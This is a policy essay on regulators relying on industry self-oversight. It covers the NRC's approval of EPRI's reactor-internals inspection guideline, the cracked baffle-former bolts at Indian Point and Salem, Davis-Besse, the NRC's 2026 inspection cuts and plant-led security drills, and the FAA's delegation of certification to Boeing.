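There are reasonable arguments for accepting an owner's promise to write an inspection plan later. Owners apply years before their licences expire, and inspection methods may improve in the meantime. A plan that Exelon wrote in 2009 would have been worse than the one it filed in 2012. The NRC also keeps its power to order a plant to shut down. But before renewal the owner has to make the case for continuing, while afterwards the NRC has to find grounds to intervene. Renewing on a promise also makes it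 harder for outsiders to object, because the plan they would need to criticise hasn't been written yet.

New York State objected when Entergy applied in 2007 to renew the licences of its Indian Point reactors, arguing among other things that Entergy had no adequate way to manage ageing in the reactor vessels and their internals. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Indian Point's Baffling Bolts* that Entergy responded by adding a commitment to its application.

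### How the industry's guideline became acceptable

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research body, submitted its guideline, MRP-227, to the NRC in January 2009. It covers the internals of all American pressurised water reactors. The NRC can review such a report once and let many plants cite it, so the regulator and utilities don't have to argue the same points at every plant.

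NRC staff sent EPRI four sets of questions. In April 2011 they published a draft evaluation for comment, and only the industry responded. Someone on the staff filed formal reasons for not concurring with the draft, which an NRC record lists alongside it. The staff issued a final evaluation in June 2011 and revised it that December, with seven conditions on the guideline and eight action items for plants that used it. EPRI then rewrote the guideline to match and published it in January 2012 as MRP-227-A, where the "A" stands for "accepted".

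EPRI's *PWR Reactor Internals Inspection and Evaluation Guidelines (MRP-227-A)* (2012) includes the staff's 2011 evaluation of the guideline. Under that evaluation, if an owner confirms that it will follow the guideline, the staff will not review its programme for the internals again, apart from the action items, and will rely on the evaluation to make the finding that the law requires for renewal. This is a strong form of endorsement, because one review of an industry document replaces a separate review at each plant.

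The last step was to cite the guideline in the GALL report, the NRC's list of acceptable ageing programmes. The NRC had done this before it finished its review, based on what its staff expected the accepted version to contain. It later issued interim guidance that brought the list into line with the final evaluation. The new GALL entry also changed the first stage for later applicants, who were now to submit an inspection plan with their application.

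### Which parts plants inspect

A plant cannot easily inspect every part of its reactor internals, so MRP-227 ranks the parts. EPRI's programme first used each part's material, stress, temperature and neutron dose to screen it for eight kinds of damage. A panel of experts then judged how likely each part was to degrade and how serious a failure would be. For the parts most at risk, engineers modelled how the aged steel would perform. They then sorted the parts into groups based on the results, operating experience and how easily a plant could reach each part.

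Primary components are the parts most susceptible to damage, or the best available substitutes where a plant can't reach those parts. Plants generally inspect them once every ten years. They inspect expansion components only when they find unacceptable damage in a related primary component. Existing inspection programmes already cover a third group adequately, and the remaining parts need no additional measures.

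According to the version of the GALL entry in EPRI's *XI.M16A (NUREG-1801 R2)*, 5% to 15% of locations are typically primary, 7% to 10% are expansion and 5% to 15% come under existing programmes. That leaves 60% to 83% with no additional inspection. The approach works if the primary components show damage first, but if another part cracks before them, the plant may not inspect it.

The NRC's main conditions dealt with places where this assumption seemed weak:

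- EPRI had put some parts in the "no additional measures" group because they were unlikely to fail, even though their failure could damage the core. The NRC moved them to the expansion group. They included the upper core plate in Westinghouse reactors.
- Certain welds in the core barrel, the steel cylinder around the core, were expansion components. The primary component linked to them was prone to ordinary stress corrosion but not to cracking from radiation, so it could look sound while the welds cracked. The NRC made the welds primary.
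- Some bolts and welds faced several kinds of damage at once, and EPRI had not fully allowed for their combined effect. The NRC made these primary too.
- Further conditions covered how much of a component plants must examine and how often they must examine it again.

The first three conditions all added inspections that the industry had left out, which is good evidence that the staff did more than approve what they received. However, the staff had not formally reviewed the technical basis for EPRI's screening thresholds and said they did not specifically endorse them. They argued that the exact values mattered less because the guideline compares parts with one another.

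The action items left other checks to plant owners. EPRI assumed in its models that a reactor ran steadily for 60 years, with fuel arranged for the first 30 so that more neutrons reached the surrounding steel, and for the last 30 so that fewer did. Each owner had to show that its reactor's history fitted these assumptions, and the staff worried that EPRI had not explained how. Owners also had to look for parts missing from EPRI's lists and confirm that their existing programmes were good enough.

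A plant can depart from most of the guideline's requirements if it writes a justification. It sends the NRC a copy for information within 45 days after a company executive approves the departure.

### The boiling-water programme

Owners of boiling water reactors have a similar programme, the Boiling Water Reactor Vessel and Internals Project (BWRVIP). It was ready earlier because parts of their reactors had already cracked. By 1994 the NRC had documented extensive cracking in the welds of the core shroud, another steel cylinder around the core, according to EPRI's *XI.M9 (NUREG-2191 R0)*.

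The BWRVIP submitted its guideline for the top guide, a grid that supports the fuel from the sides, in December 1996. The NRC sent questions, then an evaluation with open items, and accepted the guideline for existing licences in September 1999. *Acceptance for Referencing of BWR Vessel and Internals Project, BWR Top Guide* (2000) extended the NRC's acceptance to licence renewal in December 2000. Owners who then applied for renewal could commit to a guideline that the NRC had already reviewed and corrected, whereas Exelon had to commit in 2009 to the results of industry research before they were known.

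### Cracked bolts at Indian Point and Salem

The best test of MRP-227 so far came from baffle-former bolts, which are about two inches long. In a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, hundreds of these bolts attach the vertical steel plates around the fuel, called baffles, to horizontal plates called formers. Plants abroad had found cracked bolts in the late 1980s, and the NRC warned American owners about them in 1998. MRP-227-A required an ultrasonic test of every baffle-former bolt once a reactor had run for the equivalent of 25 to 35 years at full power, according to an NRC article reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2016).

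Entergy inspected the 832 bolts at Indian Point Unit 2 in March 2016, as part of the commitment it had made in its renewal application. It was widely reported that 227 were degraded. The number is correct, but "potentially degraded" would be more accurate, because it includes 31 bolts with visible damage, 182 with ultrasonic signs of cracking and 14 that the equipment could not test.

The owner of Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey had scheduled an ultrasonic test for 2019. It brought the test forward after a visual inspection in spring 2016 found damage to 18 bolts, according to Power Magazine. Other reactors of the same type were then tested too. Poehler (2017), in *NRC Inspections of Baffle-Former Bolt Examination and Repair*, gives the results for six of the seven reactors in the group most susceptible to the damage.

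| Reactor | Date of test | Years at full power | Visibly failed | Ultrasonic signs of damage | Could not be tested | Bolts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2 | March 2016 | 31.1 | 31 | 182 | 14 | 278 |
| Salem 1 | May 2016 | 27 | 38 | 135 | 16 | 189 |
| D.C. Cook 2 | October 2016 | 26.7 | 0 | 170 | 9 | 201 |
| Indian Point 3 | March 2017 | 28.6 | 0 | 256 | 3 | 270 |
| Salem 2 | April 2017 | 25.4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 129 |
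| Diablo Canyon 1 | May 2017 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 61 |

Across the six reactors, 822 bolts had failed visibly or shown ultrasonic signs of damage, and only 69 of these (8%) were visible failures. At Indian Point 3, a visual inspection would have found nothing, while the ultrasonic test identified 256 bolts. The two methods measure different things, because many cracked bolts can still carry a load. But a plant that relied on visual inspection could have reported clean results for years while its bolts were cracking. The industry's guideline rightly requires ultrasonic testing.

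The ranking also correctly identified these bolts as primary components to inspect, but its timing was wrong. Four reactors had large numbers of suspect bolts with four to eight years of the permitted window left. The NRC's *Baffle-Former Bolts* acknowledges that inspections found more damage than anticipated. EPRI's modelling had helped to set the inspection dates and to decide which parts needed no additional inspection, so the error about the bolts is a reason to look again at some of those parts.

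Results from one reactor were also a poor guide to the next. Salem 1 and Salem 2 are at the same site and had run for similar lengths of time, yet Salem 1 had 189 suspect bolts and Salem 2 had nine. If Salem 2 had been inspected first, the owner might have been much more comfortable waiting until 2019 to test Salem 1.

### How the industry and the NRC responded

Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, wrote to owners in early July 2016 and recommended earlier tests for the most susceptible reactors. EPRI's programme issued interim guidance later that month, four months after the discovery at Indian Point. Owners of reactors in the most susceptible group had to test all the bolts at the next refuelling outage. A second letter in March 2017 covered every Westinghouse plant, brought forward first tests at those where water flows downwards behind the baffles (which puts more stress on the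 bolts), and limited the time between tests. Owners had completed the first tests at all seven of the most susceptible reactors by the end of 2017.

The NRC did not order any of this. It assessed the risk, decided that no plant had to shut down immediately, and found the industry's new guidance acceptable after reviewing it. In the worst case it considered, a large pipe break could pull a baffle plate loose, which would probably damage only the nearest fuel and would be unlikely to stop the reactor from shutting down safely. Before Indian Point 2 and Salem 1 restarted, the NRC also evaluated for itself how many new bolts each one needed.

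NRC inspectors were at the plants for the work and watched the ultrasonic tests at Indian Point 3 and Diablo Canyon 1. They found no fault with the test procedures or repairs at the first three plants, but cited the owners of Indian Point 2 and Salem 1 for not formally evaluating whether the second reactor at each site was safe to keep running. The owners challenged the citations, and the NRC withdrew them after an internal review. Nine months after Indian Point 2 restarted, the test at Indian Point 3 found more suspect bolts than there had been at Unit 2. The inspectors had been right to ask whether Unit 3 was safe, but the result does not prove that it had been unsafe, because its bolts showed no visible failures and relatively few broke when workers removed them.

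The plants also removed some bolts that had passed the ultrasonic test, which provided a check on the test. Indian Point 2 replaced 51 more bolts than it had to, partly so that a laboratory could examine some of them. Poehler reports that few of the bolts that had passed broke when removed, which suggests that the test missed few damaged bolts.

In early 2019 Congress required the NRC either to revise the guidance for the most exposed reactors or to explain why it was good enough. The NRC replied on 9 April that no revision was needed and that the repairs appeared to be working. Test results at the time supported this. Retesting at Indian Point 2 in 2018 found only 13 new failures among the original bolts, and testing at D.C. Cook 2 found four.

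An inspection at Salem 1 in spring 2019 found 228 potentially degraded bolts, all but one of them originals. The owner had replaced 189 of the reactor's 832 bolts in 2016, leaving 643 originals in service. About 35% of those had gone from acceptable to suspect in three years. If the owner had kept to its original schedule and first tested the bolts in 2019, it might have found half of all 832 suspect.

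Either cracks had spread much faster at Salem 1 than elsewhere, or the 2016 test had missed some. The plant's own repairs did not show which, because in 2016 it had replaced only the suspect bolts and so had no sound ones to examine. Indian Point 2 and D.C. Cook 2 had each replaced at least 20 bolts beyond the suspect ones. These extra replacements may also have left their baffles with more reserve strength, although three plants are too few to tell. The NRC said in 2019 that it would consider whether plants needed more guidance on when to test again.

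The bolt inspections are a stronger case for relying on industry than operator training was in 1987. Their physical results could show that the programme's assumptions were wrong, and when they did, the industry changed the schedule within months. An NRC rule would almost certainly have taken longer. The weak point was the NRC's judgement that the repairs were working, which relied on second tests at only a few of the reactors.

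### Davis-Besse

The cracked bolts became known because the guideline required a suitable test and the owners reported the results. Neither safeguard worked at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee nuclear plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry control rod mechanisms through the head (the lid) of a reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked plant owners about their own nozzles and wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its refuelling outage in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency accepted a mid-February shutdown after the company described its earlier inspections of the head.

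In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor vessel head. Coolant had leaked through the crack, and its boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The plant had inspected the reactor vessel head visually during previous outages, but workers had not removed all the boric acid deposits that covered part of it, and those left behind hid any corrosion underneath. FirstEnergy's account to the NRC had made these inspections seem much better than they were. In a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company's nuclear subsidiary accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

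In February 2003 the NRC stopped leaving these inspections to the owners' discretion and ordered every pressurised water plant to inspect its reactor head on a schedule based on the head's operating time and temperature. The most susceptible plants had to examine the bare metal and test the nozzles at every refuelling outage. The NRC revised the order in 2004 and wrote inspection requirements into its regulations in 2008.

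It was reasonable for the NRC to act more forcefully over reactor heads than over bolts, because a hole in the head would cause a loss-of-coolant accident, while a few hundred cracked bolts probably would not. The NRC could also see less for itself in 2001, when it relied on a company's description of past inspections, than in 2016 and 2017, when its inspectors watched some of the tests and laboratories examined the bolts. Relying on a plant's own inspections is much safer when someone else can examine the same parts.

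### From 60 to 80 years

MRP-227-A is based on an analysis of 60 years of operation. For an owner that wants to run a plant for 80 years, the NRC's guidance in EPRI's *XI.M16A (NUREG-2191 R0)* adds a gap analysis. The owner has to identify parts that become vulnerable only after year 60 and parts whose existing damage could become significantly worse, then justify any changes to which parts the plant inspects, how and how often. An owner can skip the gap analysis if it uses a later, NRC-approved version of MRP-227 that covers 80 years.

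EPRI published an accepted Revision 1-A in December 2019, after agreeing to include the new guidance on baffle bolts. When the NRC accepted a supplement to it in 2020, Holonich, an agency project manager, told EPRI that if a plant cited the material, staff would check only that it applied to that plant and would not repeat their review. The NRC then addressed in interim guidance whether owners seeking to operate plants for 80 years could start from Revision 1-A, and whether they would still need a gap analysis for each component.

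EPRI published the final text of the latest version, Revision 2-A, in May 2025, after receiving the NRC's evaluation that January (Efsing and McGill, 2025, *Submittal of MRP-227, Revision 2-A, Final Published Version*). Sixteen years after EPRI first submitted the guideline, the NRC was still reviewing new versions of it. These reviews give the agency regular opportunities to add conditions, but the guideline has no expiry date that would force it to do so.

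For boiling water reactors, the NRC's guidance for years 60 to 80 of operation relies on the BWRVIP reports its staff have approved. Owners must also determine whether embrittlement or radiation-assisted cracking calls for extra inspections. If so, they must do the first no later than five years into that period.

Industry research can also lead to fewer inspections. In January 2025 the NRC allowed Constellation Energy to skip inspections of certain reactor vessel welds at five boiling water reactors until their licences end. EPRI's *Constellation Achieves NRC Approval to Eliminate Costly BWR Reactor Vessel Circumferential Weld* puts the saving at several million dollars per reactor every ten years. The welds are very hard to reach, and EPRI may well be right that inspecting them adds little safety. But EPRI says its analysis has no time limit as long as key technical parameters hold, and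 a plant that stops inspecting a weld will not produce the kind of evidence that showed the bolt schedule was wrong.

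## The cut in US nuclear inspections and the move to plant-led security drills

The NRC relied on INPO for training and on EPRI for ageing parts, but its own inspectors kept visiting every plant. In 2026 the agency decided to cut those inspections by more than a third and to let plants run the mock attacks that test their guards. It justified the cut mainly by the plants' good safety record, which they had built up under the earlier level of inspection.

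### How the NRC oversees operating plants

The NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. Every plant receives baseline inspections, whatever its record. At least two resident inspectors work at each site, and specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering, emergency planning and security. Plants also report performance indicators, such as their number of unplanned shutdowns.

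The NRC gives each indicator and inspection finding a colour according to its importance for safety. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasing significance. Anything worse than green can bring extra inspections under a set of rules called the Action Matrix. Most findings are green, so the plant has to fix the problem but faces no extra inspections. Inspectors leave problems they consider minor out of their reports.

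### The proposal to replace engineering inspections

Engineering inspectors look for hidden faults in safety equipment. Without inspections, these faults might be found only when the equipment is needed in an accident. In 2017 the NRC began a review to make these inspections more efficient. Lochbaum (2017), in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, reports that an NRC working group suggested covering the same areas in fewer trips, which would save 8% to 15% of the person-hours. The industry proposed replacing the inspections with self-assessments, with plants sending their results to the NRC.

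Lochbaum cited the history of Columbia Generating Station in Washington State to argue against this. During the plant's design, the regulator worried that an accident could heat the control room to 104°F (40°C), which might impair operators and equipment. The owner promised two emergency chillers that would keep the room below 78°F, and the NRC made them a condition of the 1984 operating licence.

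The owner raised the limit to 85°F in 1989. In 1998 it redefined the limit as an "effective" temperature, which accounts for humidity. This allowed the air to reach 105°F. The owner treated the change as editorial and did not ask the NRC. The plant's standby water system could meet the new limit by itself, so the owner decided it no longer needed the chillers in an accident.

The NRC eventually cited the owner for relaxing the limit. A month later the owner reported that its test of the water system was flawed. One of the system's two halves then failed a corrected test. The owner had stopped routine testing of the control room coolers 16 years earlier. In 2015 NRC inspectors found that the chillers would not have kept the room below 85°F either, because they needed a manual reset after a power cut and the operating procedures left out that step. The owner contested the finding unsuccessfully.

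Lochbaum saw no sign that the owner knew it was breaking the rules. He argued that a self-assessment would probably have repeated the owner's misunderstanding, which is persuasive because the company would have judged the plant against a limit it had wrongly relaxed. However, Lochbaum opposed the proposal and chose this case, and one case cannot show how often self-assessments would fail. The NRC itself took more than 20 years to challenge the first change. A better test would have been to have plants assess themselves and NRC inspectors recheck a sample.

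The NRC did not adopt the industry's proposal. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that from January 2023 the agency ran its own engineering inspections on a four-year cycle, with one large team inspection and three smaller ones. The commissioners ordered a review of the new arrangement at the end of its first cycle.

### What the NRC cut in 2026

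The pressure for a larger change came from Congress and the president. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up nuclear development, required the NRC to tell Congress how it would improve oversight and inspection. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks.

NRC staff first planned to improve the performance indicators and then cut inspections in areas that the new indicators covered. They dropped this plan after industry representatives told them that the agency already had enough data. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, called this a missed opportunity. (SECY-26-0014 is the number of the paper that King, the NRC's executive director, sent the commissioners in February 2026.)

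The commissioners approved an amended version of King's proposals on 25 March. Under the staff's version, inspectors would spend 1,245 hours a year at a typical plant, down from 2,018, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). This 38% cut includes savings the NRC made in 2025, when it told inspectors to check the minimum number of items in each inspection, and changes to security inspections that the commissioners approved in April.

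| Activity | At the start of 2026 | Staff proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering inspections | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every year | 175 hours every three years |
| Team inspection of how a plant finds and fixes problems | Every two years, four inspectors | End it | Every three years, two inspectors, narrower scope |
| Mock attacks | One NRC-led and one plant-led drill every three years | Two NRC-led drills every three years | No change until the end of 2028, then one plant-led drill that the NRC observes |

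The commissioners kept the team inspection because they wanted outsiders to examine how plants correct their own faults. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, valued the "fresh perspective" of inspectors who don't work at the site. But the commissioners cut engineering inspections further than the staff had asked. Chairman Ho Nieh proposed the three-year interval, arguing that inspectors could sample engineering work during other inspections, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*.

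After the vote, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gave the overall cut as 38%, but the true figure is probably higher. A 175-hour inspection every three years averages 58 hours a year, 117 fewer than the staff proposed. The team inspection adds back 35 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. If nothing else changed, the total would be about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42%. Engineering inspection alone falls by 79%.

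*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) says the changes mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies". The NRC did not, however, replace the lost inspection hours with a formal self-assessment programme of the kind the industry had wanted in 2017. It also raised the threshold for a green finding, so some problems that inspectors used to publish will now appear only in a plant's internal records. The NRC asked plants for nothing new in return for this reliance in 2026, whereas in 1985 it had asked the industry for a training programme and a deadline.

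### The evidence for the cut

King's main evidence is 25 years of performance data. The number of accident precursors each year (faults or events that make damage to a reactor core more likely) fell by about 60%. Since 2020, plants have had roughly half as many sudden reactor shutdowns a year as in the first five years of the programme, although the number has risen slightly in recent years. Since 2015, findings worse than green have been about 70% less frequent than before, and indicators worse than green 86% less frequent. Reactor closures explain little of these declines.

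Baseline inspection hours fell by 7% between 2000 and 2026, from 2,165 to 2,012 a year. King concludes that performance has improved much faster than inspection has shrunk, so there is room to cut inspection further. Weaver agrees in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, citing the safety equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Crowell called the comparison of inspection hours somewhat misleading because the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. His correction may help King's case, because if hours fell 16% from that peak while safety kept improving, the industry has already had a modest cut without obvious harm. King did not use this evidence, though it is the closest thing in the record to a test of reduced inspection. It is a weak test, because plants were adding post-Fukushima equipment during the same years and the new cut is more than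 twice as large.

### Does a good record under inspection show that less is safe?

The plants earned their record while the NRC was planning for roughly 2,000 to 2,400 hours of inspection a year at each site, so that record can't show directly what would happen at 1,200 hours. The 25 years of data would fit either of two explanations. Plants may have improved for their own reasons, in which case inspectors could safely do less, or because inspectors kept coming.

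King attributes the improvement to several causes, including plant modifications, better maintenance and extra equipment. This is the best argument for the cut, since equipment such as a backup pump stays in place when there are fewer inspections. But the equipment still has to be tested, and at Columbia half of a cooling system failed after the owner stopped routine tests.

The staff also looked for inspections that rarely found anything and proposed to shorten or merge many of them. An inspection may find little because plants have no problems in that area, or because they fix the problems before inspectors arrive. Crowell quotes a saying that the NRC teaches new inspectors, "expect what you inspect". *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, provides some evidence for this when it mentions self-assessments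 that plants conduct in anticipation of NRC inspections. If plants check their engineering partly because an inspection is due, cutting NRC inspections may reduce the plants' own checks too.

The number of findings also depends on how much inspectors look for them. Green findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, then rose again. Lochbaum made the same point in 2017, comparing self-assessment to a town that sacks its police and then records fewer arrests. King recognised the problem and gave green findings less weight than precursors and shutdowns.

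Engineering inspections are especially hard to judge by their findings. Marzano notes that most findings have very low significance because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, not equipment that has already failed. The benefit comes later, if an accident happens and the equipment works.

The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. About 100 American reactors ran for 25 years, or roughly 2,500 reactor-years, without a core melting. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as 3/2,500 per reactor-year, or one meltdown every nine years or so across today's fleet. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but that confidence has to come from engineering analysis and precursor events.

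The precursor trend also describes only the fleet as a whole. King acknowledges that it does not measure the performance of any one unit, yet the NRC reduced baseline inspections at every plant. Crowell cites the damaged reactor head at Davis-Besse, discovered two years after the new oversight began, as evidence that a single owner can fail badly in a mature industry.

The NRC responds that it will still inspect enough to notice trouble. Resident inspectors will stay, every subject will still receive some inspection, and inspectors will continue to follow up on events. King points out that every indicator worse than green in the past ten years involved the kind of plant disturbance that inspectors will still investigate. He concedes that there is no exact correlation between these trends and the inspection hours needed, but concludes that the cut will not compromise oversight.

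This is a reasonable case for some reduction but not for 38% in particular, since the same trends could have supported a cut of 20% or 60%. The NRC could have learned more by choosing some plants at random for an early cut and comparing them with the rest. Weaver suggested a partial trial, with two years of annual engineering inspections under the new format before the move to every three years, although he would have made the move whatever the inspections found. Crowell and Marzano wanted to keep annual inspections until a review supported a change. The commissioners adopted neither approach.

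### What would bring inspections back

In their decision of 25 March, the commissioners said the staff could adjust the programme again "if a significant decline in safety performance is observed". They did not say which measure would have to decline or by how much. Crowell had asked the staff to set out by the end of 2026 what would count as evidence of harm, but the decision does not include this request.

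A decline in safety could be hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet averages eight precursors a year and that the cut raises the average to 12. The yearly count varies by chance, and under the old average it would reach 14 or more in only about 3% of years. If the NRC concluded that safety had declined only after a year with at least 14, it would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 50% increase in any one year. With two years of data and a similar standard of proof, the chance would be about even.

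Some other measures are changing at the same time. The higher threshold will reduce the number of green findings even if plants get no safer. Since January 2026, white findings that plants identify themselves have not counted in the Action Matrix. This should ease Coglianese and Lazer's worry that firms will avoid looking for their own hazards. The Nuclear Energy Institute now wants the NRC to give plants credit for more of the problems they find, including those found in self-assessments just before an inspection. The NRC is also ending its separate inspection of the indicators that plants report and moving parts of that work into other inspections. It says the separate inspection rarely found serious errors.

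The commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months. About a third of plants will not have had an inspection by then, because the inspections run on a three-year cycle. The commissioners also suspended the review of the 2023 arrangement, which was due after January 2027, so the NRC replaced that programme before finishing its evaluation. A broader assessment of the combined changes is due by December 2028, after which the staff will consider whether to update the NRC's agreement with INPO.

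To reverse the cut, the NRC would also need enough inspectors. The commissioners told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". Crowell warned that short training courses could not easily replace the inspectors' skills, and recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for concentrating on new licences rather than operating plants. Resident inspectors are to take over some of the specialists' work, but seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025 (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*). Ayres and Braithwaite's warning applies here because a threat to resume inspections is weaker once the inspectors have moved to other jobs.

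### Plant-led mock attacks

In a force-on-force drill, a mock attacking force tries to reach vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop it, with laser equipment instead of live fire. The NRC has run these drills since 1991. A 2005 law requires the agency to conduct security evaluations that include the drills at least every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Because real attacks are so rare, drills are the closest available measure of how well a plant's security works.

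King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed two NRC-led drills in a single visit, because one drill might end quickly or test only one kind of attack. Some in the industry objected that this would increase oversight. On 2 April, the commissioners decided to keep one NRC-led drill for the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026. After that, the NRC will only observe a drill that the plant runs. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out its own drills by 2028.

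The commissioners also approved changes to the remaining NRC-led drills. The NRC will choose the targets, attack routes and attackers' capabilities, but a plant may write the detailed scenario for the NRC to approve. Inspectors will stop calling a plant's performance "effective" or "ineffective", and a failed drill will no longer count as a finding in itself. King argued that simulations and time-outs can distort results, and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset.

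King compared the new arrangement with operator examinations, which plants can also draft. But the NRC still administers the operating tests in those examinations, so it will have given up more control over the drills once plants run them.

Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist, objected in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the NRC would be watching a "stage-managed event" and that the conflict of interest violates the law. The legal argument is open to dispute, because the law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations but does not plainly require it to run the drills itself, and it lets the agency decide how much it must do to mitigate conflicts of interest. NRC lawyers did not object to King's proposals, but those kept the drills under NRC control.

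Lyman's practical objection is stronger. A plant that runs its own drill has an incentive to favor a scenario its guards can handle, and it could make the attack easier without breaking any rule. That risk depends largely on who will choose the attack and supply the mock attackers. The staff must address both questions in a transition plan due by June 2028.

The commissioners told the agency to adjust its oversight "promptly" if security performance declines, but they made a decline harder to see by removing the pass-or-fail result. Until the end of 2028, though, each plant should have both an NRC-led drill and a plant-led drill that the NRC observes, so the staff could compare how the same guards perform in each. The commissioners asked the staff to use lessons from both kinds of drill in the transition plan, but they have already decided to make the transition. Unless they make a new decision,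 the comparison can influence only how plants take over the drills.

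## Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees act on its behalf when they certify that a new airliner is safe to fly. It therefore relies on Boeing more heavily than the NRC relies on nuclear plants, whose employees cannot make decisions in the NRC's name even after the cuts of 2026. The FAA took this power back from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began a trial in which it and Boeing certified aircraft in alternating weeks, and in July 2026 it used the results to return the power in full.

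### How the delegation works

An Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) allows a company to run a unit that performs certain certification tasks for the FAA. The unit's members represent the FAA while they do this work, but the company employs and pays them. The FAA started the ODA programme in 2009, partly to ease its own workload, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. Boeing must leave the unit's members free to do their work, and the FAA has to judge whether they have enough time and authority to resist pressure from the rest of the company.

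A type certificate confirms that a model's design meets the safety rules. An airworthiness certificate, which Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft, confirms that the factory built that particular aircraft to the approved design and that it is safe to operate. Neither certificate replaces the other, because an aircraft can be unsafe through its design or through factory errors such as missing bolts, and the 737 MAX has had both problems.

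### The 737 MAX crashes

The crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had made it more powerful during development.

By the time the FAA approved the design, it had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing's unit. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in a 2021 audit that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the ODA's structure did not ensure that the unit's members were independent enough. But the audit also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so better compliance would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

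A House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of this result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

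The problems went beyond delegation. Senator Charles Grassley, in a letter to the FAA, cited investigators' findings that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. Even without delegation, the FAA might have approved MCAS, especially if it had relied on the same incomplete documents. But delegation meant that the people who knew most about the software's risks worked for the company that wanted it approved, and the FAA had no reliable way to learn what they knew.

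### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act limits the FAA's power to delegate work on safety-critical design features to Boeing until the agency has verified the assumptions about how pilots will behave, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The FAA must also approve the people large manufacturers choose for their units, and must try to stop companies from interfering with them. The Act also extended federal whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and contractors (Senate Commerce Committee, 2021).

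The approval of the MAX 7, a shorter version of the aircraft, gives some idea of the effect. The FAA (2026) approved its design in August 2026 after almost ten years of review. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other safety-critical areas, and required changes to the flight-control software and the crew's warnings. The FAA has therefore taken on more of the work of approving designs, although it now does less of the work of approving finished aircraft.

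### How Boeing lost the final certificates

On 26 November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the FAA decided that only its own staff would issue airworthiness certificates for the aircraft. According to the aviation blog View from the Wing, the FAA said it would keep this power until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes".

Withdrawing Boeing's authority over manufacturing did not address the cause of the crashes. Both aircraft had MCAS as the FAA had approved it, so an FAA inspector at the end of the production line would have had no reason to reject them for it. There was still a case for the decision, because Boeing had to modify every MAX it had already built before any could fly passengers again. But the failure had been in design approval, not manufacturing, so it was hard to say what Boeing would have to do to earn the authority back.

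The FAA had a clearer reason for withdrawing Boeing's authority over the 787. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2021) told the inspector general that Boeing stopped delivering 787s for several months from October 2020 and found further problems after deliveries resumed in March 2021. One defect was gaps where sections of the fuselage met. Boeing's engineers required workers to fill any gap larger than 0.005 inches, but many aircraft had larger gaps left unfilled. The FAA took over issuing the 787's certificates on 15 February 2022.

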